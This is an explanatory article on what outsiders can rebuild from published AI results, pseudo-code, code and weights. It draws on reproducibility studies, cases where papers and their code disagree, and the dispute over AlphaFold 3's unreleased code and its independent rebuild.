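# Dual-use risks of publishing source code, methods and pseudo-code for advanced AI

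## What can be published about an AI system

Developers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system can announce only a result, explain the method in a paper, give the algorithm in pseudo-code, share the source code, or post the trained model for anyone to download. Each choice lets outsiders check the work and build on it. It also helps anyone who wants to use the same system to cause harm, because AI is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) gives the example of programs that examine software for weaknesses, which are as useful for defending a network as for attacking it.

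Misuse means use with harmful intent. Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as any practice meant to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and left accidents and unintended bias to other work.

### How developers build a model

The leading AI systems are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first choose an architecture, which specifies the types of layers in the network, how they connect, and the form of the inputs and outputs. They then write training code, which feeds examples from a dataset into the network, computes a "loss" that measures how far the outputs are from the targets, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. Before training, developers also choose the hyperparameters, which are settings such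 as the number of layers, the batch size (how many examples go through the network at once) and the learning rate (how far each correction moves the weights). A separate program, the inference code, runs the trained model.

A language model trains on the task of predicting text piece by piece. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, wrote the goal as an estimate of the probability of a whole sequence *x* of ℓ tokens (words or fragments of words), which breaks down into one prediction per token:

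P̂_θ(x) = P̂_θ(x[1]) · P̂_θ(x[2] | x[1]) · … · P̂_θ(x[ℓ] | x[1 : ℓ−1])

The symbol θ stands for all the weights together. A full description of the architecture specifies the form of this function but not the values of θ, which come only from training on data. Two groups can therefore have the same program but very different systems. The program may write working software once its weights are well trained, but it produces gibberish with the random weights it starts from.

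The program for a GPT-type model, the design behind ChatGPT, can be short. Phuong and Hutter described a complete one, including training and inference, in fewer than 50 lines of pseudo-code, a stepwise outline that people can read but a computer cannot run. They compared this with a self-contained version of about 2,000 lines in the programming language C. Real programs can be shorter than that. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote training code for GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, in just over 1,000 lines of C on top of Nvidia's CUDA software (Willison, 2024, *llm.c*). In February 2026, Karpathy presented in *microgpt* a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a small GPT without outside software libraries, and he wrote that everything beyond this code only adds efficiency.

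That is a fair statement about the algorithm. But according to the explainer *microgpt demystifying llms*, a minute or so of training on a laptop produces a model that can only make up plausible names. A capable model needs a huge amount of the same kind of calculation, and the efficiency that Karpathy left out lets developers spread it over thousands of chips. This compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by a large group of researchers under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

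After the first long training run, developers refine the model for particular tasks in a stage called post-training. *AI Safety Report 2026* from heise online, another summary of the 2026 edition, said that work to improve capabilities increasingly focuses on this stage. A paper that covers only the architecture and the first run therefore leaves out a growing part of what makes a current model good.

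### The forms of release

In rough order of detail, a developer can release the following.

| Form | What it contains | What a recipient must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A claim or demonstration that a system can do something | The method, and everything after it |
| Methods description | An account in words, equations and figures of how the developers built the system | A program, any settings the paper omits, data, compute |
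| Pseudo-code | The algorithm as a stepwise outline for human readers | A working program, often the hyperparameters, data, compute |
| Inference code | The program that runs a finished model | The weights |
| Training code | The program that produces the weights | Data, compute, and hyperparameters if the code lacks them |
| Training data | The examples the model learned from | Training code and compute |
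| Weights | The numbers that training produced | The architecture, inference code, hardware to run the model |
| Ready-made tool | Model, code and interface in one package | A suitable computer and little skill |

The order is only rough because developers can release most of these pieces separately. For example, someone may publish a dataset without code, or weights without data.

Even a bare result is useful to a competitor, because it shows that the goal is reachable. Descriptions of methods vary widely in detail. Phuong and Hutter complained that some papers of more than 100 pages spend only a few lines of prose on the model itself. They also complained that, as far as they could find, nobody had published pseudo-code for the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in the five years since its invention. Researchers had nonetheless produced many variants of it in that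 time. Phuong and Hutter acknowledged that the papers may be detailed enough for practitioners, and that an experienced reader can usually guess what is missing. This suggests that skilled readers can work from prose descriptions, but many groups had also shared source code, so it is unclear how much those readers could do with prose alone.

Writing good pseudo-code takes work. Phuong and Hutter say an author has to remove the routine parts of the program, shorten names, replace loops with sums and drop some optimisations. They cite one algorithm that shrank from more than 1,000 lines of code to a toy version of 350 lines and then to 25 lines of pseudo-code, which they considered complete. One of their stated aims was to let readers write a transformer from scratch, so they, at least, thought readers could build a model from pseudo-code.

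The risk of publishing source code depends largely on which code it is. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examines what each component of a model allows an outsider to do. Withholding inference code offers little protection, because other developers can easily write their own or have a chatbot write it, and their version need not match the original. Training code is more useful, but only to someone with the data and the compute. Seger and colleagues judged that, even with the code, only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could train a leading model. They estimated that the compute would cost $10 million to $100 million at 2023 prices. An outsider who trained such a model would get different weights from the developer's, though the model might perform just as well or better.

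That barrier falls over time for any fixed level of capability. Seger and colleagues cited estimates that training GPT-3, the strongest language model of mid-2020, cost at least $4.6 million, and that training an equally powerful model cost $450,000 by September 2022.

Finding good hyperparameters takes many trial runs, so a developer who publishes the optimised values spares others that search. Brundage and colleagues observed that many groups already released source code without the hyperparameters that make it work well. Seger and colleagues also list tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of researchers and engineers, as often helpful and sometimes necessary for training advanced models. None of the forms in the table fully conveys this knowledge.

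Of the components a developer can publish, the weights add most to what a recipient can do. They are useless alone, as Seger and colleagues point out, but together with the architecture they let anyone run the model or fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset). The computing cost is very low because the developer has already paid for the initial training, which is the expensive part. The files are also small (usually under 256 gigabytes in 2023) and easy to copy. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define a model as open if its weights are widely available, whether or not its code and data are. They stress that developers cannot take back such a release and by default cannot see how people use it.

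The *Second Key Update* to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that open-weight models, which people can download, were less than a year behind the leading closed models. The report's 2026 edition found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when models are open-weight, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

Even so, not everyone who can download a large model can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, which is the practical ability to use a component. Access depends on resources, technical usability and how useful the component is. Weights that need a rack of specialised chips are more accessible to a company than to a hobbyist.

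### Access without release

A developer can also let people use a model without giving them any part of it. In hosted access, users type requests into a website or send them through a programming interface (API), the model runs on the developer's servers, and users receive only the output. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) places hosted access in the middle of a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. Solaiman argues that an API allows a fair amount of outside research while still letting the developer track activity, limit the rate of requests and enforce safety controls. The developer can also cut off a user's access.

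The same model can be offered both as a hosted service and as a download. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) describes Stable Diffusion, an image generator that its developer, Stability AI, offered through a web interface called DreamStudio and as a direct download. Controls on the website don't affect people who download the model. Stability AI had meant to begin with hosted access alone, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later.

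Managed access falls between hosting and open download. The developer gives sensitive code, data or models only to vetted users. Solaiman considers this a real obstacle, but an unreliable technical barrier where users receive files, since they can pass them on. Hosting can also reveal information that the developer withheld. Outsiders used test results from OpenAI's API to work out the undisclosed sizes of the GPT-3 models, though this is far less than obtaining the models themselves.

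### The 2018 report on malicious use

Machine-learning researchers have long published their work by default. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) traces the habit to early leaders of the field, who set out to make sharing the norm so that others could evaluate each advance and the field could progress. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was an early and prominent challenge to that default. It grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and appeared a year later with 26 authors from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

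Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI researchers take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and let the prospect of misuse influence what they study and how they share it. They also asked whether researchers should sometimes withhold or delay findings for security reasons. They cited the precedent of computer security, where people who discover a flaw commonly keep it quiet until the software's maker has had a chance to fix it. They suggested studying several ideas, including a risk assessment before publication, sharing within a trusted circle, and "central access", in which customers use a capability from a central provider without seeing the technical details. They endorsed none of these outright, and they emphasized the benefits of openness.

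An appendix arranges the forms of release along a line. It runs from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudo-code, to source code together with trained models and tutorials. The less a developer shares, the more skill and compute another group needs to recreate the capability, and the same gap slows legitimate research. (Recreation means building a system of comparable capability without the original developers' code or weights.)

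The line is sound as a first approximation, but it puts source code and trained models at the same end. This matters little for a small program. For a large model, going from code to weights can cost many millions of dollars, far more than going from pseudo-code to code. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that there might be more than one axis. They also doubted that holding back would be easy, since other researchers were reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks. But a group that has reproduced an algorithm may still lack the data and compute to train a strong model with it.

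The first prominent test came in February 2019, when OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 and held back the full model, the dataset and the training code. Drawing on the dispute that followed, Crootof, one of the 26 authors, argued that a developer can be open about what a system does, and about the reasons for secrecy, without explaining how to build it. She cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had distinguished openness about source code or data from openness about capabilities, goals and plans.

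### What can be rebuilt, and when that is dangerous

Deciding what to publish about an AI system requires judging what a recipient can rebuild or modify from a given form of release, and at what level of capability the result becomes dangerous. What a recipient can do with a document depends as much on their skills and resources as on its contents. Fifty lines of pseudo-code may be enough for an experienced engineer with a budget but useless to someone who cannot program.

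Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology such as web search already allow. In early 2024 they reviewed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation and cyberattacks, and found that past studies mostly had not assessed marginal risk clearly. A few months earlier, Seger and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be capable enough to pose extreme risks, and concluded that developers should not open-source some of them, at least at first. The disagreement is partly a difference in scope, since Kapoor and colleagues were mostly assessing the evidence on existing models and expected the risk to change as models improved.

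Neither question is enough by itself. Anyone with a laptop can run the 200 lines of microgpt, but the program only produces a list of invented names. By contrast, even a partial description of a model that could give real help with a biological weapon might be too much to publish if enough readers had the skill, data and compute to fill in the rest.

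## What pseudo-code leaves out

People who try to reproduce a machine-learning paper's results without looking at the authors' code, which is called independent reproduction, succeed more often than not, according to the best available evidence, which comes from a single researcher. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes trying to implement 255 papers between 2012 and 2017, mostly for a software library he was writing. He wrote all the code himself, apart from standard libraries, and excluded any paper whose official code he had seen before he succeeded. He reproduced 162 of the papers (63.5%).

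He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. Where a paper claimed an improvement of several orders of magnitude, he required only the same order of magnitude, so a 300-fold speed-up matched a claim of 700-fold. Where a paper ranked its method against rivals, at least 90% of the rankings had to agree. As a last resort he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones, and he judged outputs such as generated images by eye. These criteria test a paper's claims. Someone who only wants a working system can settle for less, so some of the failed reproductions may have been usable programs.

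### Four kinds of pseudo-code

Raff sorted the papers into four classes according to their pseudo-code. An appendix gives the number of successes in each.

| Class | What the paper contains | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No pseudo-code | 79 | 58 (73%) |
| Step-code | A list of terse, high-level steps, or steps that refer to other parts of the paper for details | 57 | 23 (40%) |
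| Ordinary | An outline with enough detail to feel mostly complete | 102 | 67 (66%) |
| Code-like | Detail close to that of a real program, or actual code | 17 | 14 (82%) |

Papers with code-like descriptions did best, as one would expect, but papers with no pseudo-code came second, ahead of those with ordinary pseudo-code. Papers with step-code came last by a wide margin. If the type of pseudo-code made no difference, gaps this large would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 tries.

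Raff's explanation is that authors who manage without pseudo-code have explained the algorithm well in some other way, while step-code makes readers go back and forth through the paper. His readability scores fit this. They are based on how many times he had to read a paper before he had fully implemented it, with one reading scored as "Excellent" and six or more as "Low". Of the 57 papers with step-code, 29 scored Low, compared with about 17 expected if pseudo-code and readability were unrelated. Of the 79 papers without pseudo-code, 24 scored Excellent, compared with an expected 14.

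These figures can't rule out that the papers without pseudo-code simply describe easier algorithms. Authors choose whether to write pseudo-code, and a method that fits into two equations hardly needs any. The figures therefore don't show that deleting the pseudo-code from a finished paper would help anyone rebuild the system. The code-like papers' lead is also fragile, since two more failures among the 17 would have put them behind the papers without pseudo-code. The poor result for step-code is harder to dismiss because it rests on more papers.

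A follow-up, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020), uses dates from Raff's reference manager and code repository to work out how long 90 of the successful attempts took. The median was 53.5 days and the mean 218.8, since some papers took him years. These are calendar days, and he was often busy with other things. With the other recorded features held equal, his chance of finishing a paper at any given moment was about twice the baseline if it had no pseudo-code and about half the baseline if it had step-code. Ordinary and code-like pseudo-code made almost no difference. He had to guess how long he spent on the failures, so the time figures are rougher than the success counts.

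### What else predicted success

Hyperparameters mattered a good deal. Raff reproduced 72% of the papers that gave their settings or described the search method and range (138 of 192), and 38% of those that did neither (21 of 55). He also did better with shorter programs, reproducing 80% of the algorithms that took up to 500 lines of code and 47% of those that needed more than 1,500.

Readability predicted whether he could reproduce a paper better than any other feature of the paper did. He reproduced all 45 papers he rated Excellent and only 14 of the 75 he rated Low. The link is partly circular, because a paper that is hard to implement gets more readings and therefore a worse score.

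Raff also wrote to the authors with questions about 50 of the papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, caution that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been readier to help, and that large replication studies in other disciplines found no similar benefit from involving the original authors. Raff wondered whether a reply just encouraged him to keep going. Even if only part of the effect is real, a few emails can supply something that a paper lacks, so a developer who withholds code but answers technical questions discloses more than the published document does.

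Ten of the papers needed a cluster, meaning many computers working together. Raff had access to clusters but reproduced none of the ten. He suspected that the software for such work was immature, or that papers left out how the machines were connected and how the work was divided between them, but he could confirm neither. He reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. He warns against reading much into his results by topic, but they suggest that deep-learning methods of that period were fairly easy to rebuild at small scale and harder to rebuild when they needed many machines. Larger groups may cope better. Pineau and colleagues note that others reproduced AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go-playing program) and BERT (a Google language model) within months of their release.

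Whether a paper's code had been released made no significant difference to Raff's results, which is unsurprising because he never looked at the code. Released code makes a large difference to people who use it. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to replicate 30 highly cited AI studies in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024). They fully or partly reproduced 86% of the studies that shared code and data, but only 33% of those that shared data alone. It didn't matter much if the code was badly documented or partly missing. The samples are tiny (6 of 7 papers and 5 of 15, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026)), but the gap is wide and in the expected direction.

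The figure of 63.5% probably doesn't carry over very far to other readers and other systems. Many of the algorithms were well known, other people had already reproduced them, and Raff could consult lecture notes, so some of the missing detail came from outside the papers. On the other hand, he worked alone and intermittently, sometimes on subjects in which he was no expert, and a specialist team might have succeeded where he failed. His longest successful effort spanned four and a half years. The newest papers date from 2017, before the era of large language models. The study is much better evidence of which descriptions are easy to follow than of anyone's chance of rebuilding a current system from its technical report.

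### Ten lines for an image classifier

Raff kept no record of why attempts failed, but from memory he listed unclear notation, missing steps, mathematical derivations left to the reader, and hyperparameters or other "minor" details that turned out to matter a lot. The following pseudo-code looks complete but omits many such details. It is a harmless example that trains a small network to recognise handwritten digits. The letter w stands for all the weights, and the arrow means "becomes".

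```
 1  load the labelled images and clean them
 2  set aside one tenth of the images for validation
 3  initialise the weights w
 4  repeat
 5      for each batch of training images x with labels y
 6          p ← network(x, w)
 7          loss ← cross_entropy(p, y)
 8          g ← gradient of loss with respect to w
 9          w ← w − learning_rate × g
10  until accuracy on the validation images stops improving
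```

In line 6 the network predicts which digit each image shows. Line 7 uses cross-entropy, a standard loss, and the gradient in line 8 gives the direction in which to change each weight. Every line is correct, and Raff might well have classed the whole as ordinary pseudo-code, but a programmer still has to make at least five decisions to implement it.

| Decision | Line | What a bad guess does |
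|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 1 | Pixel values that run from 0 to 255, when the other settings assume 0 to 1, can make training unstable. Copies of one image in both the training and validation sets make the accuracy look better than it is. |
| Initialisation | 3 | If all the weights start at the same value, the units within a layer all learn the same thing. If they start too large, the numbers can blow up on their way through the layers, and if they start too small, the signal fades. |
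| Learning-rate schedule | 9 | With a rate that is too high, the loss jumps about or grows without limit. With one that is too low, the network has learned little by the time the programmer gives up. A good rate for the start is often too high for the end. |
| Numerical precision | 6–9 | Sixteen-bit numbers save time and memory, but very small corrections can round to zero and very large ones can overflow and ruin the weights. |
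| Stopping rule | 10 | A programmer who stops at the first dip in accuracy gets an undertrained network. One who waits too long may get a network that has memorised the training images and does worse on new ones. |

Line 7 also doesn't specify whether the loss for a batch is the sum of the losses for its images or their average. With 64 images in a batch, using the sum makes every correction 64 times larger, so a learning rate that works for one version may make training fail with the other.

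Real papers leave out the same sort of thing. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) lists vague descriptions of training and data preparation among the main obstacles to reproduction, and duplicates shared between training and test data as a known error. Even complete instructions may not determine the result. *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (Raff and Farris, 2022) cites research that found considerable labelling errors in MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits, and other research in which random behaviour inside standard software libraries could shift results by 10%.

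With most of these mistakes, the program still runs to the end but produces a mediocre classifier, and the programmer has to work out which guess was wrong. If each of the five decisions has four plausible options, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. For handwritten digits this is only a nuisance, because a run takes minutes and common libraries have sensible defaults for most of the choices. But when a single full-scale training run costs millions of dollars, a developer can afford very few.

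### Tacit know-how

An experienced engineer would know from earlier projects which few of the 1,024 combinations to try first, what the loss should look like after a few minutes, and what has usually gone wrong when it looks different. People pick up this tacit know-how by doing the work. Some of it is hard to put into words, and much of it probably seemed too obvious or dull to include in a paper.

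Word2vec, a method from 2013, is a small example. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. It learns from "positive" pairs of words that occur near each other and from random "negative" pairs. In the university lecture *Vector Semantics 5*, Fleck says that the basic algorithm needs tweaks to perform well, as similar algorithms often do. One tweak is to use between 2 and 20 times as many negative pairs as positive ones. Someone who has only the basic algorithm would have to discover this.

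Such knowledge is easily lost, even among people who have the official code. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReproBridge* that people who get an experiment running often leave their decisions buried in conversations and command histories, so the next person has to start again. They had five people rerun the main results of 36 recent papers using the papers' original materials, with AI coding assistants allowed. Of 1,463 measurements, 70.3% were compatible with the published numbers. For another 12.5%, the code ran but gave different numbers, and for 12.7%, missing files, incompatible software or faults in the code prevented reproduction. The rest needed more computing power or access than the team had.

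Wang and colleagues then had an AI model work through each paper and record what it had learned as repaired code, installation instructions, scripts to launch each experiment and a guide explaining each choice. With this package, AI agents reproduced 92.6% of the measurements that the five people had confirmed, up from 76.4% with the original code. So a good part of this know-how can be written down, and it then stops being a barrier. But these agents started from working or nearly working code. A reader of pseudo-code has more gaps to fill, and nobody has measured how much a similar guide would help there.

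A team that has trained a similar model already knows most of what pseudo-code leaves out, but a newcomer has to learn it by trial and error or hire someone who knows it.

### When the paper and the code disagree

Sometimes the program that produced a paper's results does something different from what the paper describes. Word2vec is the best-known case. Its inventors published both papers and code, and the method spread very widely. Goldberg and Levy, who were specialists in the field, found the papers' account "somewhat cryptic and hard to follow" and struggled to work out the reasoning behind the equations (*word2vec Explained*, 2014). According to Raff and Farris, six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the code performs different steps from those in the paper.

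İrsoy, Benton and Stratos (2020), in *Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram*, traced one concrete error in the code. In the variant of word2vec called CBOW, the program predicts a word from its C neighbours by averaging their vectors. Each neighbour supplies one C-th of the average, so each should receive one C-th of the correction:

correction to each neighbour's vector = (1/C) × correction to the average

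The official program left out the factor 1/C, and so did two popular libraries in their default settings. Researchers had believed for years that CBOW was inferior to skip-gram, the variant that predicts the neighbours from the word. When İrsoy and colleagues restored the factor, CBOW's average score on five tests of word similarity and analogy rose from 64.7 to 68.9, compared with 66.0 for skip-gram. A reader who worked only from the equations could have built the better version.

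Raff and Farris go further, claiming that the mismatch made word2vec impossible to reproduce. They suggest that the field would have been better off if its inventors had not released the code, because other people's failures would have forced them to correct the paper. They admit that this is opinion and that they don't know how to test it. The first claim looks too strong, at least for CBOW, since İrsoy and colleagues derived the right update from the stated objective and got good results with it. However, they compared their results with those of other software, not with the figures in the original paper.

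Raff and Farris's second example is Adam, a widely used method for adjusting the weights during training (it would replace line 9 of the pseudo-code above). This time the paper and the code agree, but neither explains how the inventors chose the default settings. Researchers in many subfields began changing the defaults for their own networks, which made later work harder to reproduce.

Later researchers also found a problem with combining Adam and weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With the plain update in line 9, adding a penalty for large weights to the loss has the same effect. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) proves that this equivalence fails for Adam. Adam rescales each weight's update according to the size of its recent gradients. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam rescales the penalty too, so weights with large gradients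 shrink less than the others. The paper's remedy, AdamW, applies the shrinkage separately. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) adjusts the rule again by tying the strength of the decay to the learning rate. A line of pseudo-code such as "update w using Adam with weight decay" can therefore mean at least three different algorithms.

It is unclear how often papers and their code outright disagree. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 confirmed cases from 72 papers, excluding ordinary bugs and differences in default settings. In 55% of them the code did something different from what the paper described, and in the rest one of the two left out a step. About half concerned the core algorithm or the loss. In one case, the paper scales and shifts a layer's values by numbers of any size, while the code first squeezes those numbers into the range from 0 to 1. The cases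 came from public complaints and reproduction reports, so they don't show how common mismatches are in papers generally. Even with both the paper and the code, the best AI models tested found fewer than half of the mismatches. Someone who has both can at least run the code and see which version works, but a reader with only the paper may never suspect that the code differs.

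## AlphaFold 3: a system published as pseudo-code

Raff worked alone, and rarely on anything that needed many machines. AlphaFold 3 is a better test of what expert teams can do with the pseudo-code of a large, leading system. Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, published it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. They provided pseudo-code and a website with limited access, but did not release the source code or the weights. By late November, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built and released a model of similar accuracy.

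### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape affects which other molecules can bind to it. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2021, predicted protein shapes. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to complexes in which proteins bind DNA, RNA, ions or ligands (small molecules, such as drugs, that bind to proteins).

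The user enters the sequence of each chain and the chemical structure of each ligand. The program searches databases for related sequences from other organisms and lines them up, because amino acids that changed together during evolution are probably close together in the folded protein. A large network called the trunk then builds a table with an entry for every pair of units in the complex. A unit is an amino acid, a building block of DNA or RNA, or an atom of a ligand.

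A diffusion module, which works much like an image generator, turns this table into coordinates for every atom. In training, it receives a known structure with random noise added to the atoms' positions and learns to predict the correct ones. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and refines it into a finished structure in small steps, as EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, explains in its AlphaFold course. Another module estimates how reliable each part of the result is.

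Abramson and colleagues tested the system on 428 complexes of a protein and a ligand. They counted a prediction as correct if the ligand's atoms were, on average, less than 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) from their measured positions. AlphaFold 3 greatly outperformed Vina, a standard program for this task, even though only Vina received information about the protein's true structure. But AlphaFold 3 got the handedness of a molecule wrong in 4.4% of cases, and its best prediction for antibodies kept improving with up to 1,000 runs from different random starting points.

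### What the paper disclosed

The paper's supplement contains 31 algorithms in pseudo-code, long explanations of the components, and tables of input features and training hyperparameters. The main text gives the number of blocks in each part of the network, the number of examples per training step (256) and the three stages of training, which use progressively larger pieces of molecules. The experimental data came from public sources, mainly the Protein Data Bank, a free archive of measured structures. Readers therefore had to guess far less than they did with the ten-line image classifier.

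Diffusion models tend to generate plausible but false structure for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. To discourage this, DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 3 on predictions by AlphaFold-Multimer, an older extension of AlphaFold 2 that typically represents such parts as long, extended loops. Outsiders could make similar predictions because DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2's code and weights.

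The code availability statement for AlphaFold 3 itself ends with "Code is not provided." People could use the model only through the AlphaFold Server, a website for non-commercial work. It accepted ten jobs a day at first and only ligands from a fixed list, so nobody outside the two companies could try the system on a new drug molecule.

### The dispute over the missing code

Ten scientists, led by Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco, sent *Nature* an open letter less than a week after the paper appeared. More than 1,000 people had signed it by the end of May, Fay Lin reported in the biotechnology magazine GEN. In the letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues argued that the limits on the website kept scientists from checking the paper's broad claims or using the system on a large scale. They thought the paper disclosed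 only as much as would have suited an announcement on a company website.

They also wrote that turning the pseudo-code into a working program that came close to the original's performance would take "months of effort" and waste time and resources. Even then, with so little access to the original, it might be hard to confirm that the copy matched it. They added that training such models was becoming too expensive for universities.

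One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He asked for the code repeatedly during the review and did not get it. According to GEN, he told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and *Nature* then published the revised paper without showing it to him, although he had contacted the journal several times. *Nature*'s policy requires authors to make code promptly available to readers "without undue qualifications", but the editors reserve the right to decide whether authors must release all of it.

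### Biosecurity and commercial motives

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, brought safety into the dispute by saying that the journal considers many factors when authors want to withhold code, including biosecurity and the ethical problems it raises. If the code stays closed, the journal arranges a substitute with the authors, such as pseudo-code, which the reviewers see. Her full reply, which appears in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein*, describes how the journal makes these decisions in general. She did not say that biosecurity was the deciding factor for AlphaFold 3.

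DeepMind gave a commercial reason. Pushmeet Kohli, its vice president of research, told a *Nature* reporter that the company had to balance access for scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024), an opinion piece by a doctoral student in computer science, quotes this remark and notes that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as a reason. John Jumper, one of the AlphaFold 3 paper's senior authors, reportedly told the press that the two companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risk.

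DeepMind had also cited safety in September 2023, when it published AlphaMissense, a model for studying rare genetic diseases. It released the source code but withheld parts of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". Johnson wanted AlphaFold 3 released the same way. He argued that researchers could then train their own copy and examine it, while people with bad intentions could not reproduce it quickly.

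The restrictions on AlphaFold 3 fit the commercial explanation better than the biosecurity one. A ban on commercial use protects Isomorphic's business but would hardly deter someone planning harm, though the short list of permitted ligands could have served either purpose. Publishing the pseudo-code and settings would also have been odd if biosecurity had been the main concern, since expert groups could use them to build a version without the website's limits.

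After the protests, Kohli and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic said they were working to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The release came in November 2024, under a licence that excluded commercial use. The package, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, contains inference code but no weights. Researchers have to request the weights through a form and may use them only if they received them directly from Google. DeepMind was still the only source of the weights in 2026, according to *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), which compares the program's results on different hardware.

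### Faults in the pseudo-code

By June 2024, Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University had started to rebuild the system from the pseudo-code. Ligo, a biotechnology start-up, did the same. Ligo's *AlphaFold3 Open-Source Implementation* apparently dates from before DeepMind released its code, because the original program is treated as unknown in Ligo's notes. The notes list three places where the supplement looked wrong.

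In AlphaFold 3's pseudo-code, each block of the module that processes related sequences passes information to the table of pairs before it updates its own data, so the last block's update never affects the prediction. Ligo put the update first, as AlphaFold 2 does.

Another is a formula that weights the training loss according to the noise level *t*. Ligo concluded that a typing error had confused an addition with a multiplication, and went back to the formula in the earlier diffusion paper that DeepMind had followed:

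weight = (t² + σ²) / (t · σ)²

Here σ is a constant for the typical spread of the data. With the formula as printed, the loss at the start of training was about 100 to 1,000 times larger. The weight also rose at high noise levels, where it should be low according to the earlier paper.

Ligo was least sure about the layers of the diffusion module. As printed, a layer applies two operations to its input *a* and keeps only their sum:

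a ← attention(a) + transition(a)

Networks of this type normally add each result to what was there before:

a ← a + attention(a), then a ← a + transition(a)

These additions, called residual connections, help the training signal pass through many layers. Ligo's network learned much faster with them, but it is unclear from the supplement whether DeepMind omitted them on purpose.

*Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes the same three changes in the MIT team's model, Boltz-1. These readers knew AlphaFold 2 and the research on diffusion well enough to notice that something was wrong. A less experienced programmer might have copied the pseudo-code exactly and got a program that ran but learned badly.

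The pseudo-code also offered little guidance on reducing memory use. Ligo's first, straightforward diffusion module often ran out of memory because each training batch needs 48 copies of the module. Another step, which the paper describes as less demanding than its predecessor, took four times as much memory as an optimised version of the older step. A contributor then wrote a custom routine that used less than a tenth as much memory on long sequences. Without this kind of engineering, a full-size model may not fit on the available chips.

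Ligo trained a test model for 4,000 steps, which took ten hours on eight A100 chips (high-end Nvidia processors). The model could predict the structures of only single proteins, which AlphaFold 2 could already do.

### The independent versions

Boltz-1 is the clearest case of rebuilding from pseudo-code. Wohlwend and colleagues began by reproducing AlphaFold 3 as its supplement describes it, then tried to improve on it. The first version of their paper appeared on 20 November 2024, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). That was 196 days after the *Nature* paper and less than three weeks after DeepMind released its code, so that code can't have contributed much to Boltz-1.

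The MIT team trained its model on the same public archive as DeepMind, with the same cut-off date. It added about 270,000 predicted structures from OpenFold, an earlier project by AlQuraishi's group that rebuilt AlphaFold 2 in a form others could train. Training took 68,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 8.7 million examples. AlphaFold 3 took nearly 150,000 steps of 256 examples each, or about 38 million, and roughly four times the computing time. Wohlwend and colleagues attribute some of the reduction to their own improvements. Because compute was still limited, they could test design changes only on a smaller network and could not measure what each one contributed to the final model.

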